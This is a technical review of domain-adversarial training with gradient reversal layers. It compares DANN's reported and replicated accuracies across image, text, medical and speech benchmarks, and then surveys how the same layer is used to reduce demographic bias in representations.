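Ganin and colleagues used networks with two or three convolutional layers for digits and traffic signs. For photographs of office objects, even the largest domain had only 2,817 images, too few to train a deep network from scratch, so they started from AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The table gives their accuracies in percent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The last three rows use Office-31, whose domains are Amazon product pictures, digital SLR photographs and webcam photographs.

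| Source | Target | Source-only | DANN | Trained on target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 56% |
| Synthetic digits | SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 80% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 43% |
| Synthetic traffic signs | real traffic signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 46% |
| Amazon | Webcam | 64.2 | 73.0 | – | – |
| SLR camera | Webcam | 96.1 | 96.4 | – | – |
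| Webcam | SLR camera | 97.8 | 99.2 | – | – |

(The paper prints 52.9% as the share for MNIST-M, but its own accuracies give 56%.)

The smallest gain on digits, 4.4 points, came from adapting synthetic digits to SVHN, but it closed the largest share of its gap. Ganin and colleagues generated the 500,000 synthetic digits from computer fonts and adjusted the colours, positions and blur by hand to imitate SVHN. This left little for adaptation to fix apart from the clutter around real house numbers, yet DANN still removed a third of the source-only model's errors.

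None of the settings described for the original experiments depended on target labels. The learning-rate schedule was chosen for low error on the source, and the schedule for $\lambda$ was not tuned. In this respect, the original results are more realistic than many later ones.

The conference paper by Ganin and Lempitsky gives different figures for the same transfers. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 81.5% on MNIST-M, and from 59.2% to 71.1% on the SVHN-to-MNIST transfer. Even the source-only accuracy on MNIST-M, which involves no adaptation, differs by five points between the two versions. The conference paper reports a smaller gain than the other version from SVHN to MNIST (12 points against 19) but a larger one on traffic signs (15 against 10). Neither paper reports how much the digit and sign results vary between runs, so each gain could easily be several points off.

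The Office-31 experiments used the network from Tzeng and colleagues' *Deep Domain Confusion*, but replaced its penalty on the distance between average features with a domain classifier. From Amazon to Webcam, accuracy was 73.0% with the classifier and 61.8% with the penalty. In the conference version, which used fewer labelled source images and averaged over five random splits, the figures were 67.3% and 59.4%. These results are some of the best early evidence that a trained adversary detects differences that averages miss. The other two transfers left almost nothing to improve, because SLR and webcam photographs show similar objects in similar surroundings.

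DANN did not improve accuracy in the transfer from MNIST to SVHN, where the source-only model classified about 25% of the house numbers correctly. Ganin and colleagues compared the features learned in each direction. Even before adaptation, a network trained on SVHN mixed the two domains to some extent, because house numbers are so varied that its features also suit plain digits, whereas a network trained on MNIST kept the domains far apart. Since the MNIST network misclassifies about three quarters of the SVHN images, aligning the domains is unlikely to match each digit in SVHN with the same digit in MNIST.

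### Product reviews and pedestrians

The gains on the Amazon reviews were much smaller. Over the twelve pairs of product categories, DANN was on average 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary network and 0.3 points more accurate than a linear support vector machine. DANN beat the ordinary network on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two. Three of the nine wins were by 0.1 points. The largest win was 2.2 points, from DVDs to electronics, and the largest loss was 1.4 points, from books to electronics.

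Ganin and colleagues report a probability of 0.87 that DANN is the better of the two networks. This falls short of the usual standard for significance, and it measures how reliably DANN wins rather than the size of its gain. With 3,000 to 6,000 test reviews per pair, each accuracy has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.8 points. The one-point average gain on the denoising autoencoder's features is more convincing, but about 60% of it comes from two transfers, books to electronics and DVDs to electronics.

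Adaptation worked on the rotated crescents. In the ordinary network, the tips of two crescents with different labels had almost the same features. After adversarial training, the four tips lay in separate corners of the feature plot, and target points were spread evenly among source points. The task is close to ideal for the method because both domains contain the same two classes in the same proportions and differ only by the rotation.

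The joint paper's last experiment is on person re-identification, where a system receives a picture of a pedestrian from one camera and has to find the same person among pictures from another. The network converts each picture into 500 numbers, and pictures with similar numbers count as the same person. Because this task has no classes, Ganin and colleagues replaced the label loss with a loss on pairs of pictures. They attached the domain classifier as usual. Each domain was a dataset from a different set of cameras.

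Adversarial training improved the matching in all eight source–target pairs tested. It helped most when one of the two datasets was PRID, which looks least like the others. The results appear only as curves, without a table. The improvement came only after "the sufficient number of iterations", which was 20,000 for some pairs and 50,000 for others, and the paper gives no rule for choosing this number without target labels.

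### Twenty methods with the same tuning

By 2021, papers were reporting that new methods beat DANN by large margins. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 conference papers and found that few included new runs of DANN. Most copied its scores from earlier papers, so the new methods benefited from years of improvements in training practice and DANN did not.

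They therefore implemented the methods of 20 papers in one code base. For every transfer task, they tried 100 random settings of each method at each of two places where the alignment loss could attach, then did five training runs with the best settings. For photographs, all methods started from the same ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the source. They measured accuracy on target images that no method had trained on. They used target labels to choose the settings, so the results show what each method can do with ideal tuning.

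| Target accuracy (%) | Source-only | DANN | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, 6 transfers | 81.3 | 86.7 | 88.7 |
| Office-Home, 12 transfers | 62.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.7 | 93.8 | 95.9 |

DANN beat the source-only model on Office-31, Office-Home and MNIST-M. The best methods on Office-31 and MNIST-M combined DANN with another loss. Several of DANN's successors did worse than DANN. Maximum classifier discrepancy scored 84.3% on Office-31 and 61.9% on Office-Home, where it was below the source-only model. ADDA was below the source-only model on both. CDAN beat DANN by 0.3 points on Office-Home but was behind it on Office-31 and MNIST-M.

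The 93.8% on MNIST-M is far above the 76.7% and 81.5% in the original papers. The difference is not a fair measure of progress, because the network had already learned MNIST before adaptation started and the search used target labels. But it does show how strongly DANN depends on its settings. When Musgrave and colleagues attached the domain classifier to the final class probabilities instead of an earlier layer, accuracy fell to 69.1% on MNIST-M but rose to 67.2% on Office-Home.

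They also compared the best method's lead over DANN in the new experiments with the lead reported in papers from 2021. On the Office-31 transfer with the largest lead, it was 15.7 points on average in the 2021 papers and 5.6 in the new experiments. On Office-Home, the figures were 20.3 and 7.9.

A more recent replication, *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025), found the same problem. DANN averaged 63.1% on the twelve Office-Home transfers, 5.5 points above its commonly published score. Three newer methods fell below their published scores, by 1.3, 2.0 and 13.0 points. The largest drop was for SRT-S, the strongest of the three, whose lead over DANN shrank from 27.8 points as published to 9.3 in the replication. That drop is large enough that the replication may have differed from the original in more than tuning, but even without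 SRT-S, the pattern is that published scores understate how well old baselines perform.

### Training without any target data

Domain generalisation is a harder test, because the adversary can only compare the training domains with each other. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for this setting with seven image datasets, each containing several domains. One domain at a time is used for testing, and the network trains on the others.

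Their baseline was plain training on the pooled examples from all the training domains. It used a ResNet-50 for the five photographic datasets and strong data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and recolouring of the training images). DANN and seven other methods used the same network and augmentation. The researchers tried 20 random settings for every method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

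They chose among the settings in three ways. The table shows the average accuracy over all seven datasets.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Plain training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| training domains left out one at a time | 63.8 | 61.2 |
| examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.2 |

DANN did worse than plain training under all three rules. The 2.6-point gap in the second row is less reliable than it looks, because more than three quarters of it comes from two sets of altered MNIST digits on which DANN's results varied widely between repetitions. On the other five datasets, the gap is 0.8 points.

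DANN's effect also varied between datasets. With settings chosen on the training domains, it gained 1.3 points on VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, and lost 2.8 points on DomainNet, which ranges from photographs to quick drawings. Both differences are several times their standard errors. A version of DANN whose adversary also received the true class averaged 66.1% under the first rule, slightly below the ordinary version.

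None of the other methods beat plain training by more than a point on average either. Plain training beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including Office-Home, where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to the larger network, the augmentation and careful tuning. They describe augmentation as a way to remove features. A network that sees the same chair in many random colours learns to ignore colour, which is what a domain adversary would train it to do if the domains differed in colour. If the designer can guess how the domains will differ, augmentation removes the same features without the instability of min-max training.

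DomainBed's results are evidence against the idea that features which hide the differences between known domains will also work well on an unknown one. They provide little evidence about ordinary unsupervised adaptation, where the adversary receives examples from the target domain.

### Shifts from real applications

Most adaptation benchmarks involve changes of style, such as from photographs to drawings. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested methods on shifts that occur in practice, between hospitals, countries, cameras or customers. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight existing datasets and ran DANN on six of them.

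They tuned every method separately for each dataset by random search, using labelled examples from domains that were neither source nor target. For example, they trained a tumour detector on data from some hospitals, chose its settings on data from another and tested it on data from a third. The tuning therefore used more labels than pure unsupervised adaptation allows, but none from the target domain. All methods used the same augmentation on photographs and satellite images.

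| Task | Shift | Measure | Plain training | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | new hospital | accuracy, % | 82.0 | 68.4 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | later years | accuracy in the worst region, % | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| Estimate wealth from satellite images | new countries | correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Identify animals in camera-trap photos | new cameras | macro F1, % | 32.2 | 31.9 |
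| Predict the activity of molecules | new molecular structures | average precision, % | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| Predict star ratings from reviews | new reviewers | accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, % | 54.2 | 53.3 |

(Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms, with every species counting equally.)

DANN did worse on average in all six. On land use and animals, the differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. On tissue slides, runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 7 points for plain training and 9 for DANN, but the averages differ by almost 14 points, which is hard to explain by chance. DANN also did clearly worse on molecules and wealth.

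The method's failure on these shifts is probably not due to a faulty implementation, because the same code beat plain training when Sagawa and colleagues adapted from photographs to sketches in DomainNet.

On tissue slides, augmentation alone provided most of the accuracy gain that adaptation could offer. Hospitals stain their slides differently, so the colours vary, and random recolouring imitates this variation. It raised the accuracy of plain training from 70.8% to 82.0%. DANN used the same recoloured images but scored below 70.8%. Other methods did benefit from unlabelled target slides. Pretraining the network to group similar image patches, with a method called SwAV, raised accuracy to 91.4%, and repeated training on the network's own predicted labels gave 86.7%.

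DANN also did worse in the source domains, where its accuracy on tissue slides fell from 90.6% to 86.9% and its correlation on wealth fell from 0.66 to 0.50. The reversal therefore removed information that the label predictor needed in the source domains as well as the target. For wealth, a plausible reason is that countries differ in wealth, so features that do not reveal the country cannot fully reveal wealth either. The camera traps have a similar problem because species frequencies differ between locations. The experiments did not test whether these differences, known as label shift, caused the losses.

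### Fake speech from unfamiliar datasets

Gradient reversal gives a small gain in Liang and colleagues' study of synthetic speech, where the adversary predicts which dataset a recording comes from. They trained the detector on 4.9 million recordings and tested it on fourteen test sets. They measured the equal error rate (lower is better), which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects real speech.

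Averaged over the test sets, the equal error rate fell from 9.48% to 9.38%, which is almost no change. It improved on seven test sets and got worse on the other seven. Half of the test sets come from datasets that also supplied training data, and the other half come from datasets that were new to the detector. Averaging the two halves separately gives a clearer picture:

| Equal error rate (%) | No second classifier | Dataset adversary (reversal) | Dataset and fake/real classifier (no reversal) |
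|---|---|---|---|
| 7 test sets from training datasets | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 7 test sets from new datasets | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| All recordings pooled | 12.6 | 11.9 | 13.1 |

Gradient reversal lowered accuracy somewhat on familiar datasets and raised it somewhat on new ones, as one would expect if the detector had relied on features specific to each dataset. But the version without reversal, in the last column, was more accurate on both familiar and new datasets.

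Gradient reversal did best on the pooled figure, which uses one threshold for all recordings. A detector can rank recordings well within each dataset but give consistently higher scores in one dataset than in another, so a shared threshold makes errors in both. Reversal probably makes the scores more comparable by hiding which dataset a recording came from. A shared threshold is needed in practice because nobody knows which dataset a suspicious phone call belongs to.

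An additional experiment tested the effect of the reversal by training the second classifier to predict only the dataset, as the adversary does, but without reversing the gradient. Compared with this setup, the reversal lowered the average error rate from 10.1% to 9.4% and the pooled rate from 14.8% to 11.9%. The choice of label also mattered, because an adversary that predicted the language of the recording raised the average error rate to 11.2%, which was worse than using no adversary.

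Liang and colleagues used only one network architecture and did not report the variation between runs. Two larger detectors on the same public leaderboard, with 500 million and 1 billion parameters compared with their 315 million, had average error rates below 6%. A larger or better-trained network can evidently reduce error more than any of these changes to the loss.

### How the kind of shift affects the gain

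In the original image experiments, DANN gained most when the source-only model was moderately accurate. It gained nothing when that model's accuracy was 25%, 19 to 24 points when it was 52% to 55%, and 4 points when it was 87%. Part of the reason is that a model at 96% has little room to improve. If the source-only model is very poor, alignment has no starting point for matching the right classes.

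Musgrave and colleagues' results for individual transfers show the same effect within one dataset, Office-Home, which has four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. In the three transfers to clip art, the source-only model was right only 42% to 45% of the time, and DANN added 8.5 points on average. In the other nine transfers, DANN added 1.3 points on average and slightly reduced accuracy in two. The network was pretrained on more than a million photographs, so it already classified photographs and product pictures well, but not clip art.

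However, the size of the shift alone does not explain the losses in WILDS, because DANN also did harm on some large shifts. In the successful cases, the domains differ mainly in appearance, such as a new background behind the same digits or a drawing instead of a photograph of the same objects. Images from different camera traps or countries also differ in content. A domain classifier cannot distinguish the two kinds of difference, so the reversed gradient pushes the network to remove both from its features.

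### Better pretraining changes the baseline

The photo experiments of 2015 used AlexNet, and those of 2020 and 2021 mostly used ResNet-50. Today's pretrained networks are much stronger, which raises the accuracy of the source-only model and changes how much adaptation can add. *PAS* summarises several studies of this effect. In one of them, a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, the best pretraining without any target data beat the best adaptation methods. With a modern pretrained network, older adaptation methods outperformed newer ones, but no method was best on every benchmark, and adaptation sometimes lowered accuracy.

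Adaptation can also depend on pretraining. Tang and Jia (2023) studied transfers from synthetic to real images and found that without pretraining, none of the adaptation methods they tried beat the source-only model. These two findings are compatible. Good pretrained features already place a target chair nearer to source chairs than to source tables, so alignment is more likely to match chairs with chairs. But once the features are good enough, hardly any mismatch is left to correct.

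*PAS* turns this idea into a score that anyone can compute before adapting. It averages the pretrained features of each source class, measures the distance from every target example to the nearest class average, $d_1$, and to the second nearest, $d_2$, and computes

$$\text{PAS} = \text{average of } \frac{d_2-d_1}{d_2} \text{ over the target examples}.$$

A target example at distances 0.2 and 0.5 contributes 0.6 because it clearly belongs with one class, while one at distances 0.45 and 0.5 contributes only 0.1. Across four image benchmarks, higher scores correlated with higher target accuracy after adaptation, for DANN and other methods. The score helps in choosing a pretrained network or a source domain, but it does not predict how much accuracy an adversary will add, because a network whose features already separate the target classes would do well without one.

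*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, from October 2026, also suggests that adversarial training helps less when the network is pretrained. It includes DANN among its baselines and tests its own adversarial method with and without pretrained weights. The new method's advantage was greatest when the network learned its features from scratch. With pretrained weights and a single source domain, ViT-B, a standard Vision Transformer, scored higher than the new method. This evidence is less direct than a comparison of the same modern network with and without a reversal layer, but it agrees with the earlier studies.

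### What is lost when nobody has target labels

In principle, DANN should never do much worse than plain training, because setting $\lambda$ to zero turns it into plain training. It can do worse in practice because the selection rule sometimes picks too large a $\lambda$ when a smaller value, or zero, would have been better.

Musgrave and colleagues measured what this costs. On eleven of their transfers, they chose DANN's settings with rules that do not use target labels, after discarding any model whose source accuracy had dropped by more than 2% relative to the source-only model. They then compared the target accuracy with the best available:

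| Selection rule | Average loss for DANN (points) | Standard deviation across transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted source error (You and colleagues' method) | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Sparse neighbourhoods among target features | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| InfoMax | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Dense neighbourhoods among target features | 11.5 | 14.4 |

With ideal settings, DANN's gain over the source-only model on the same eleven transfers averages 7.7 points, and nearly half of the total gain comes from MNIST-M. The best rule would leave about two points of gain, and two of the other three would turn the gain into a loss. These estimates are rough because the gains and losses come from separate training runs and different target images. The large standard deviations matter as much as the averages, because a rule that works on one transfer may fail badly on another.

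The original neighbourhood rule favours models whose target features form dense neighbourhoods, but the opposite rule worked better for DANN. This disagreement illustrates how uncertain the accuracy gain on a new domain is.

Published results rarely reflect the accuracy lost when models are selected without target labels. Of the 49 papers that Musgrave and colleagues examined, 35 had official code, and in 30 of those the code selected models by their accuracy on all the target labels. Six of the papers with code described a selection rule that needs no target labels, such as reverse validation, but the code for five of those six used the target labels.

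This may also help explain why DANN did worse than the unadapted model for Kaloga and Kodrasi, who tuned it on source data only. Someone with a new, unlabelled target domain is working under their conditions rather than those under which DANN improved accuracy on Office-31.

Labelling some target data avoids the problem, though Musgrave and colleagues point out that such labels are better used for training than for choosing settings. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with the true labels of the additional images, accuracy on land use in the worst region rose from 34.8% to 58.7%, while none of the adaptation methods got above 37.8%. That required labels for a very large number of images, but even a few can help. In their traffic-sign experiment, Ganin and colleagues added ten labelled real images of each of the 43 signs to the synthetic ones and used DANN on the remaining unlabelled real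 images. This gave a lower error than either the labels or the adaptation alone.

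## How is the same layer used to reduce bias?

A gradient reversal layer works the same way whatever the classifier above it predicts. If that classifier predicts a protected attribute, such as gender, instead of a domain, training pushes the network toward features that don't reveal the attribute. The rest of the architecture stays the same. Training is easier than in domain adaptation in one respect, because both groups have task labels, so the label loss trains the network on both men and women.

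Deleting the attribute from the input is simpler, but the remaining data often reveals it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained classifiers to predict job applicants' gender from CVs after removing names, pronouns and titles from the biographies. The classifiers were right 75% to 80% of the time, depending on which language model encoded the text. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because men and women were equally common.

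### Two meanings of "fair"

Let $A$ be the attribute, $Y$ the true label and $\hat Y$ the decision, each either 0 or 1. Demographic parity requires that both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1).$$

Equalised odds requires equal rates among people with the same true label:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

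A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this for only one of the two labels, such as the qualified applicants.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and a company considers two hiring rules.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 70 |
| Hired under rule 1 | 45 qualified, 0 unqualified | 30 qualified, 15 unqualified |
| Hired under rule 2 | 54 qualified, 4 unqualified | 27 qualified, 7 unqualified |

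Rule 1 satisfies demographic parity, since it hires 45% of each group. But it hires every qualified woman and only three quarters of the qualified men. Rule 2 satisfies equalised odds, since it hires 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups. It hires 58 men and 34 women, so it fails demographic parity.

No useful rule can satisfy both conditions here. If a rule selects the same share $t$ of qualified applicants and the same share $s$ of unqualified ones in both groups, it selects $0.6t+0.4s$ of the men and $0.3t+0.7s$ of the women. The difference is $0.3(t-s)$, which is zero only if qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to be hired.

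### Matching the adversary to the criterion

An ordinary adversary receives only the features, and training against it is meant to produce demographic parity. If the features have the same distribution for men and women, so does every decision computed from them.

In practice, the features hide the attribute imperfectly, so it helps to know how large the remaining gap in demographic parity can be. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, score an adversary by adding its accuracies on the two groups and subtracting 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. They prove that the gap is never larger than the best adversary's score.

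The proof uses the decision as a guess about the attribute. Under rule 2, an adversary could guess "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected. It would be right about 58% of the men and 66% of the women, which gives a score of 0.24, equal to the gap between the two hiring rates, 58% and 34%. The best adversary scores at least as high, so the gap can't exceed its score. If the best adversary averages 55% accuracy over the two groups, no classifier trained on the features can have a gap above 10 points. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, had already derived such a limit from the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence used in domain adaptation. Both results require the best possible adversary, and the one used in training may be much weaker.

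The same adversary makes equalised odds harder to achieve. In the example, a feature that perfectly encoded who is qualified would also reveal something about gender, because 60% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified. The reversed gradient would therefore push the network to encode qualification less accurately, even though that is the most useful feature for its predictions.

The solution is to penalise only the information about gender that goes beyond what the true label already reveals. One way is to give the adversary the true label as an extra input:

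```python
adversary_input = torch.cat([GradReverse.apply(f, lam), y], dim=1)
```

Here `y` is a column of true labels, added after the reversal layer and only during training. Since the adversary is already given the true label, the network can encode qualification without a penalty. It only has to give qualified men and qualified women the same distribution of features, and do the same for unqualified men and women. Any decision based on such features satisfies equalised odds. When the distributions don't match exactly, Madras and colleagues prove that the gaps between men and women in false positive and false negative rates add up to no more than the score of the best adversary that is given the label.

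An adversary that receives the true class along with the features needs at least one hidden layer. A linear adversary would apply the same weights to the features in both classes, so it could miss a difference that runs in opposite directions among qualified and unqualified applicants. Another option is to train a separate adversary for each class. Both designs resemble CDAN, which gives its domain classifier the predicted class, but they can use the true class instead.

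### From alternating updates to the reversal layer

Edwards and Storkey were inspired by the domain-adaptation work of Ganin and colleagues and noted that the groups can count as domains, but they trained with alternating updates instead of a reversal layer. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) attributes gradient reversal layers to them, but their published algorithm has none. Edwards and Storkey's network could also include a decoder that reconstructs the input from the features, to keep the features useful for other tasks.

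The experiments used two datasets. Adult contains census records of 45,222 Americans, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. The second contains about 100,000 hospital records of diabetes patients, and the task is to predict who will return to hospital, with race as the protected attribute. The comparison method sorted people into clusters that reveal as little as possible about their group. Both methods were run with 100 random settings on each of five splits of the data, and the score was accuracy minus $t$ times the gap in demographic parity.

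On Adult, the adversarial method had the better average score for every $t$ between 0 and 3, and most of the differences were statistically significant. On the hospital records, its advantage was significant for values of $t$ up to about 2. The comparison is fair because both methods had the same number of attempts, but it includes only one competing method.

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a gradient reversal layer in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* to study which examples the adversary should train on. They argued that this choice determines the fairness criterion. Training the adversary on everyone targets demographic parity, while training it only on high earners targets equal opportunity for high earners, because the model is then pushed to remove information about gender only within that class.

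Their experiments on Adult used a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and averaged ten runs. Without an adversary, it had an accuracy of 82.3% and these gaps between men and women:

- 19.1 points in how often it predicted a high income
- 10.8 points in accuracy on low earners
- 5.9 points in accuracy on high earners.

The results with an adversary, which appear only as plots, matched the theory. Training the adversary on high earners helped most with the gap for high earners, and training it on low earners helped most with the gap for low earners. Training it on both groups helped on all three measures. Accuracy fell in most of these experiments.

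In their experiments, training the adversary on only 500 people with a known attribute, or 1.5% of the training data, usually had a clear effect. The adversary also worked much better, and varied less between runs, when its examples included equal numbers of men and women.

However, balancing the sample can change which fairness criterion the training aims at. If all four combinations of gender and income are equally common in the adversary's data, a feature that equals the true income label reveals nothing about gender in that data. The network can then keep this feature, even though it would violate demographic parity in the real population. Aiming at demographic parity still allows balancing the genders, but requires keeping the share of high earners within each gender unchanged.

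### A correction to the reversed gradient

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary the final prediction instead of the features. For equalised odds, it also receives the true label. They updated the predictor's weights $W$ by descending along

$$\nabla_W L_P-\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P-\alpha\,\nabla_W L_A,$$

where $L_P$ is the prediction loss and $L_A$ is the adversary's loss. Without the middle term, this is the update that a reversal layer with strength $\alpha$ would produce.

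The middle term addresses the problem that, with a fixed reversal strength $\alpha$, an update can still help the adversary. Suppose the prediction loss has gradient $(2,3)$, the adversary's loss has gradient $(1,0)$, and $\alpha=1$. With the reversal layer, the combined gradient is $(2,3)-(1,0)=(1,3)$. A descent step lowers the first weight, which also lowers the adversary's loss, so the network gets better at its task but reveals more about the attribute.

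The projection is the part of the prediction gradient that points along the adversary's gradient, here $(2,0)$. Subtracting it as well gives $(-1,3)$, and a small step now raises the adversary's loss while still lowering the prediction loss. In general, the corrected update equals gradient reversal with a strength that changes at every step:

$$\lambda=\alpha+\frac{\nabla_W L_P\cdot\nabla_W L_A}{\|\nabla_W L_A\|^2}.$$

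In the example, this gives $\lambda=3$. A standard reversal layer can't compute this value because it never receives the two gradients separately, so the method needs extra code and usually a second backward pass. The guarantee holds only for the current adversary and very small steps.

Edward Raff and Jared Sylvester returned to the simpler layer in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (2018).

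### Features that other people can use

Madras and colleagues considered a company that sells data to other companies and cannot control how they use it. An adversary on the features can protect against both a careless buyer and one that wants to discriminate. An adversary on the final prediction does not help, because the buyer trains a new predictor.

They trained with alternating updates and replaced the adversary's usual cross-entropy loss with the average absolute error in each group, so a large group cannot dominate its training. On the Adult dataset, the adversary designed for a given fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the gap in that criterion was small.

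Their main test used insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over 70 as the protected attribute. They trained the features to hide age within each class of an index of serious illness, then froze them. They then trained ordinary classifiers on these features for ten other tasks, each predicting whether a patient had claimed for a particular kind of medical condition. The table shows the average gap in equalised odds over the ten tasks, where each gap is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates.

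| Features | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Original data | 0.26 |
| From a network with no fairness training | 0.24 |
| From a network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.23 |
| From a network with an adversary on its predictions | 0.25 |
| From a network with an adversary on its features | 0.16 |

Attaching the adversary to the features gave the smallest gap in seven of the ten tasks, with only slightly more errors than the alternatives. Penalising predictions made almost no difference once the task changed. This is good evidence for attaching the adversary to the features if other people will reuse them. The network tested had no reversal layer, but a reversal layer in the same position would train the features towards the same goal.

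The early methods differ in what the adversary receives as well as in how they update the network:

| Method | Adversary receives | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Storkey | features | alternating steps |
| Beutel and colleagues | features, from chosen classes | gradient reversal layer |
| Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell | prediction, plus the label for equalised odds | reversed gradient with projection |
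| Madras and colleagues | features, plus the label for equalised odds | alternating steps |

### Scoring job applicants

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested gradient reversal on 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each CV has three suitability scores: one unbiased, one biased by gender and one biased by ethnicity. They trained the networks on the gender-biased scores, which stand in for the records of a company that had discriminated. They then counted how many of the 100 applicants with the highest unbiased scores also appeared in each network's top 100.

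They repeated this with nine language models that encoded the biographies, and with two versions of the text. "Scrubbed" biographies contain no names, pronouns or titles. The table shows averages over the nine models.

| Biographies | Reversal layer | Best applicants found | Gap between men and women | Women per man in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | no | 67% | 54 points | 0.28 |
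| original | yes | 76% | 31 points | 0.55 |
| scrubbed | no | 74% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| scrubbed | yes | 78% | 19 points | 0.76 |

On the original biographies, the layer narrowed the gap for all nine language models. The gap for RoBERTa, the model the paper recommends for this setting, fell from 55 points to 21. But scrubbing the text without an adversary worked better, reducing RoBERTa's gap to 13 points.

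Using the layer with scrubbed text narrowed the gap for five language models and widened it for four. RoBERTa's gap rose from 13 points to 25. The top 100 applicants include only about 50 of each gender, so one person changes a group's result by two points, and some of these differences are probably noise. On average, the models did identify more of the best applicants with the layer. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that the layer complements scrubbing but cannot replace it.

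### Explanations of hate speech

A hate-speech detector can be equally accurate for several groups and still give worse explanations for some of them. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured this gap on 20,148 social media posts. Human annotators had marked the words that justified their judgement. An attribution method estimated which words the detector relied on, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how well these matched the marked words. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores among eight groups, including women, refugees and Jewish people.

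An adversary behind a reversal layer learned to predict which group a post was about. Adding it to the detector reduced the gap from 0.058 to 0.036 with one attribution method and from 0.049 to 0.028 with another. Training the detector on the marked words reduced the gaps only to 0.052 and 0.043. Doing both gave the smallest gaps, 0.030 and 0.020.

The adversary did not reduce the detector's quality in this experiment. Macro-F1 was 72.4% without it and 73.5% with it. Increasing the adversary's weight from 0.1 to 1 halved the average gap, from 0.048 to 0.024, and lowered macro-F1 by 0.4 points. These results are encouraging but uncertain, because the baseline macro-F1 is 69.1% in one of the paper's tables and 72.4% in another, and the ablation doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

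### When the training labels are wrong for one group

Parikh and colleagues tested a problem that hiding the attribute does not address. In their face images, the training outlines for half of the women were too small. They also used microscope images of cells, some artificially tinted, and photographs of skin lesions, where they drew looser outlines for half of the images of darker skin. The table shows the average overlap with the correct outlines in percent, followed by the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

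| Images | No correction | Reversal layer | Conditioning on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 93.1, gap 5.5 | 92.4, gap 6.7 | 96.8, gap 0.5 |
| Cells | 91.2, gap 4.4 | 91.8, gap 3.7 | 91.8, gap 3.6 |
| Skin lesions | 81.7, gap 19.6 | 80.3, gap 13.9 | 85.8, gap 6.7 |

On faces, the reversal layer worsened average performance and widened the gap between groups. On skin lesions, it narrowed the gap but also lowered average performance, so part of the narrowing must have come from worse outlines on lighter skin.

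The method in the last column gives the network each person's group during training instead of hiding it, and the network learns both styles of outline. For new images, the network always receives the group with the better labels, so it draws every outline in that group's style. This method did far better than the reversal layer on faces and skin lesions, and about as well on cells.

A plausible reason is that hiding gender leaves the wrong labels in place. A network that cannot distinguish the groups has to compromise between correct and incorrect outlines, which spreads the errors to all groups. Conditioning avoids this, but it requires knowing which group has the better labels, and it reproduces the bias if the labels for all groups are biased.

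### Speech

In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), Lin, Tsai and colleagues survey more than 400 studies and list many uses of gradient reversal. Researchers have used it to make speech recognition less dependent on accent, to align the speech of children and adults, and to remove information about gender from systems that detect depression or emotion. One group used it to remove bias related to the gender of the people who labelled the emotions.

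The layer sometimes makes results worse. When a system had to recognise the same speaker at different ages, using a plain reversal layer to hide age raised the equal error rate. Lin and colleagues also warn that training can be unstable and that the unwanted information is often not fully removed.

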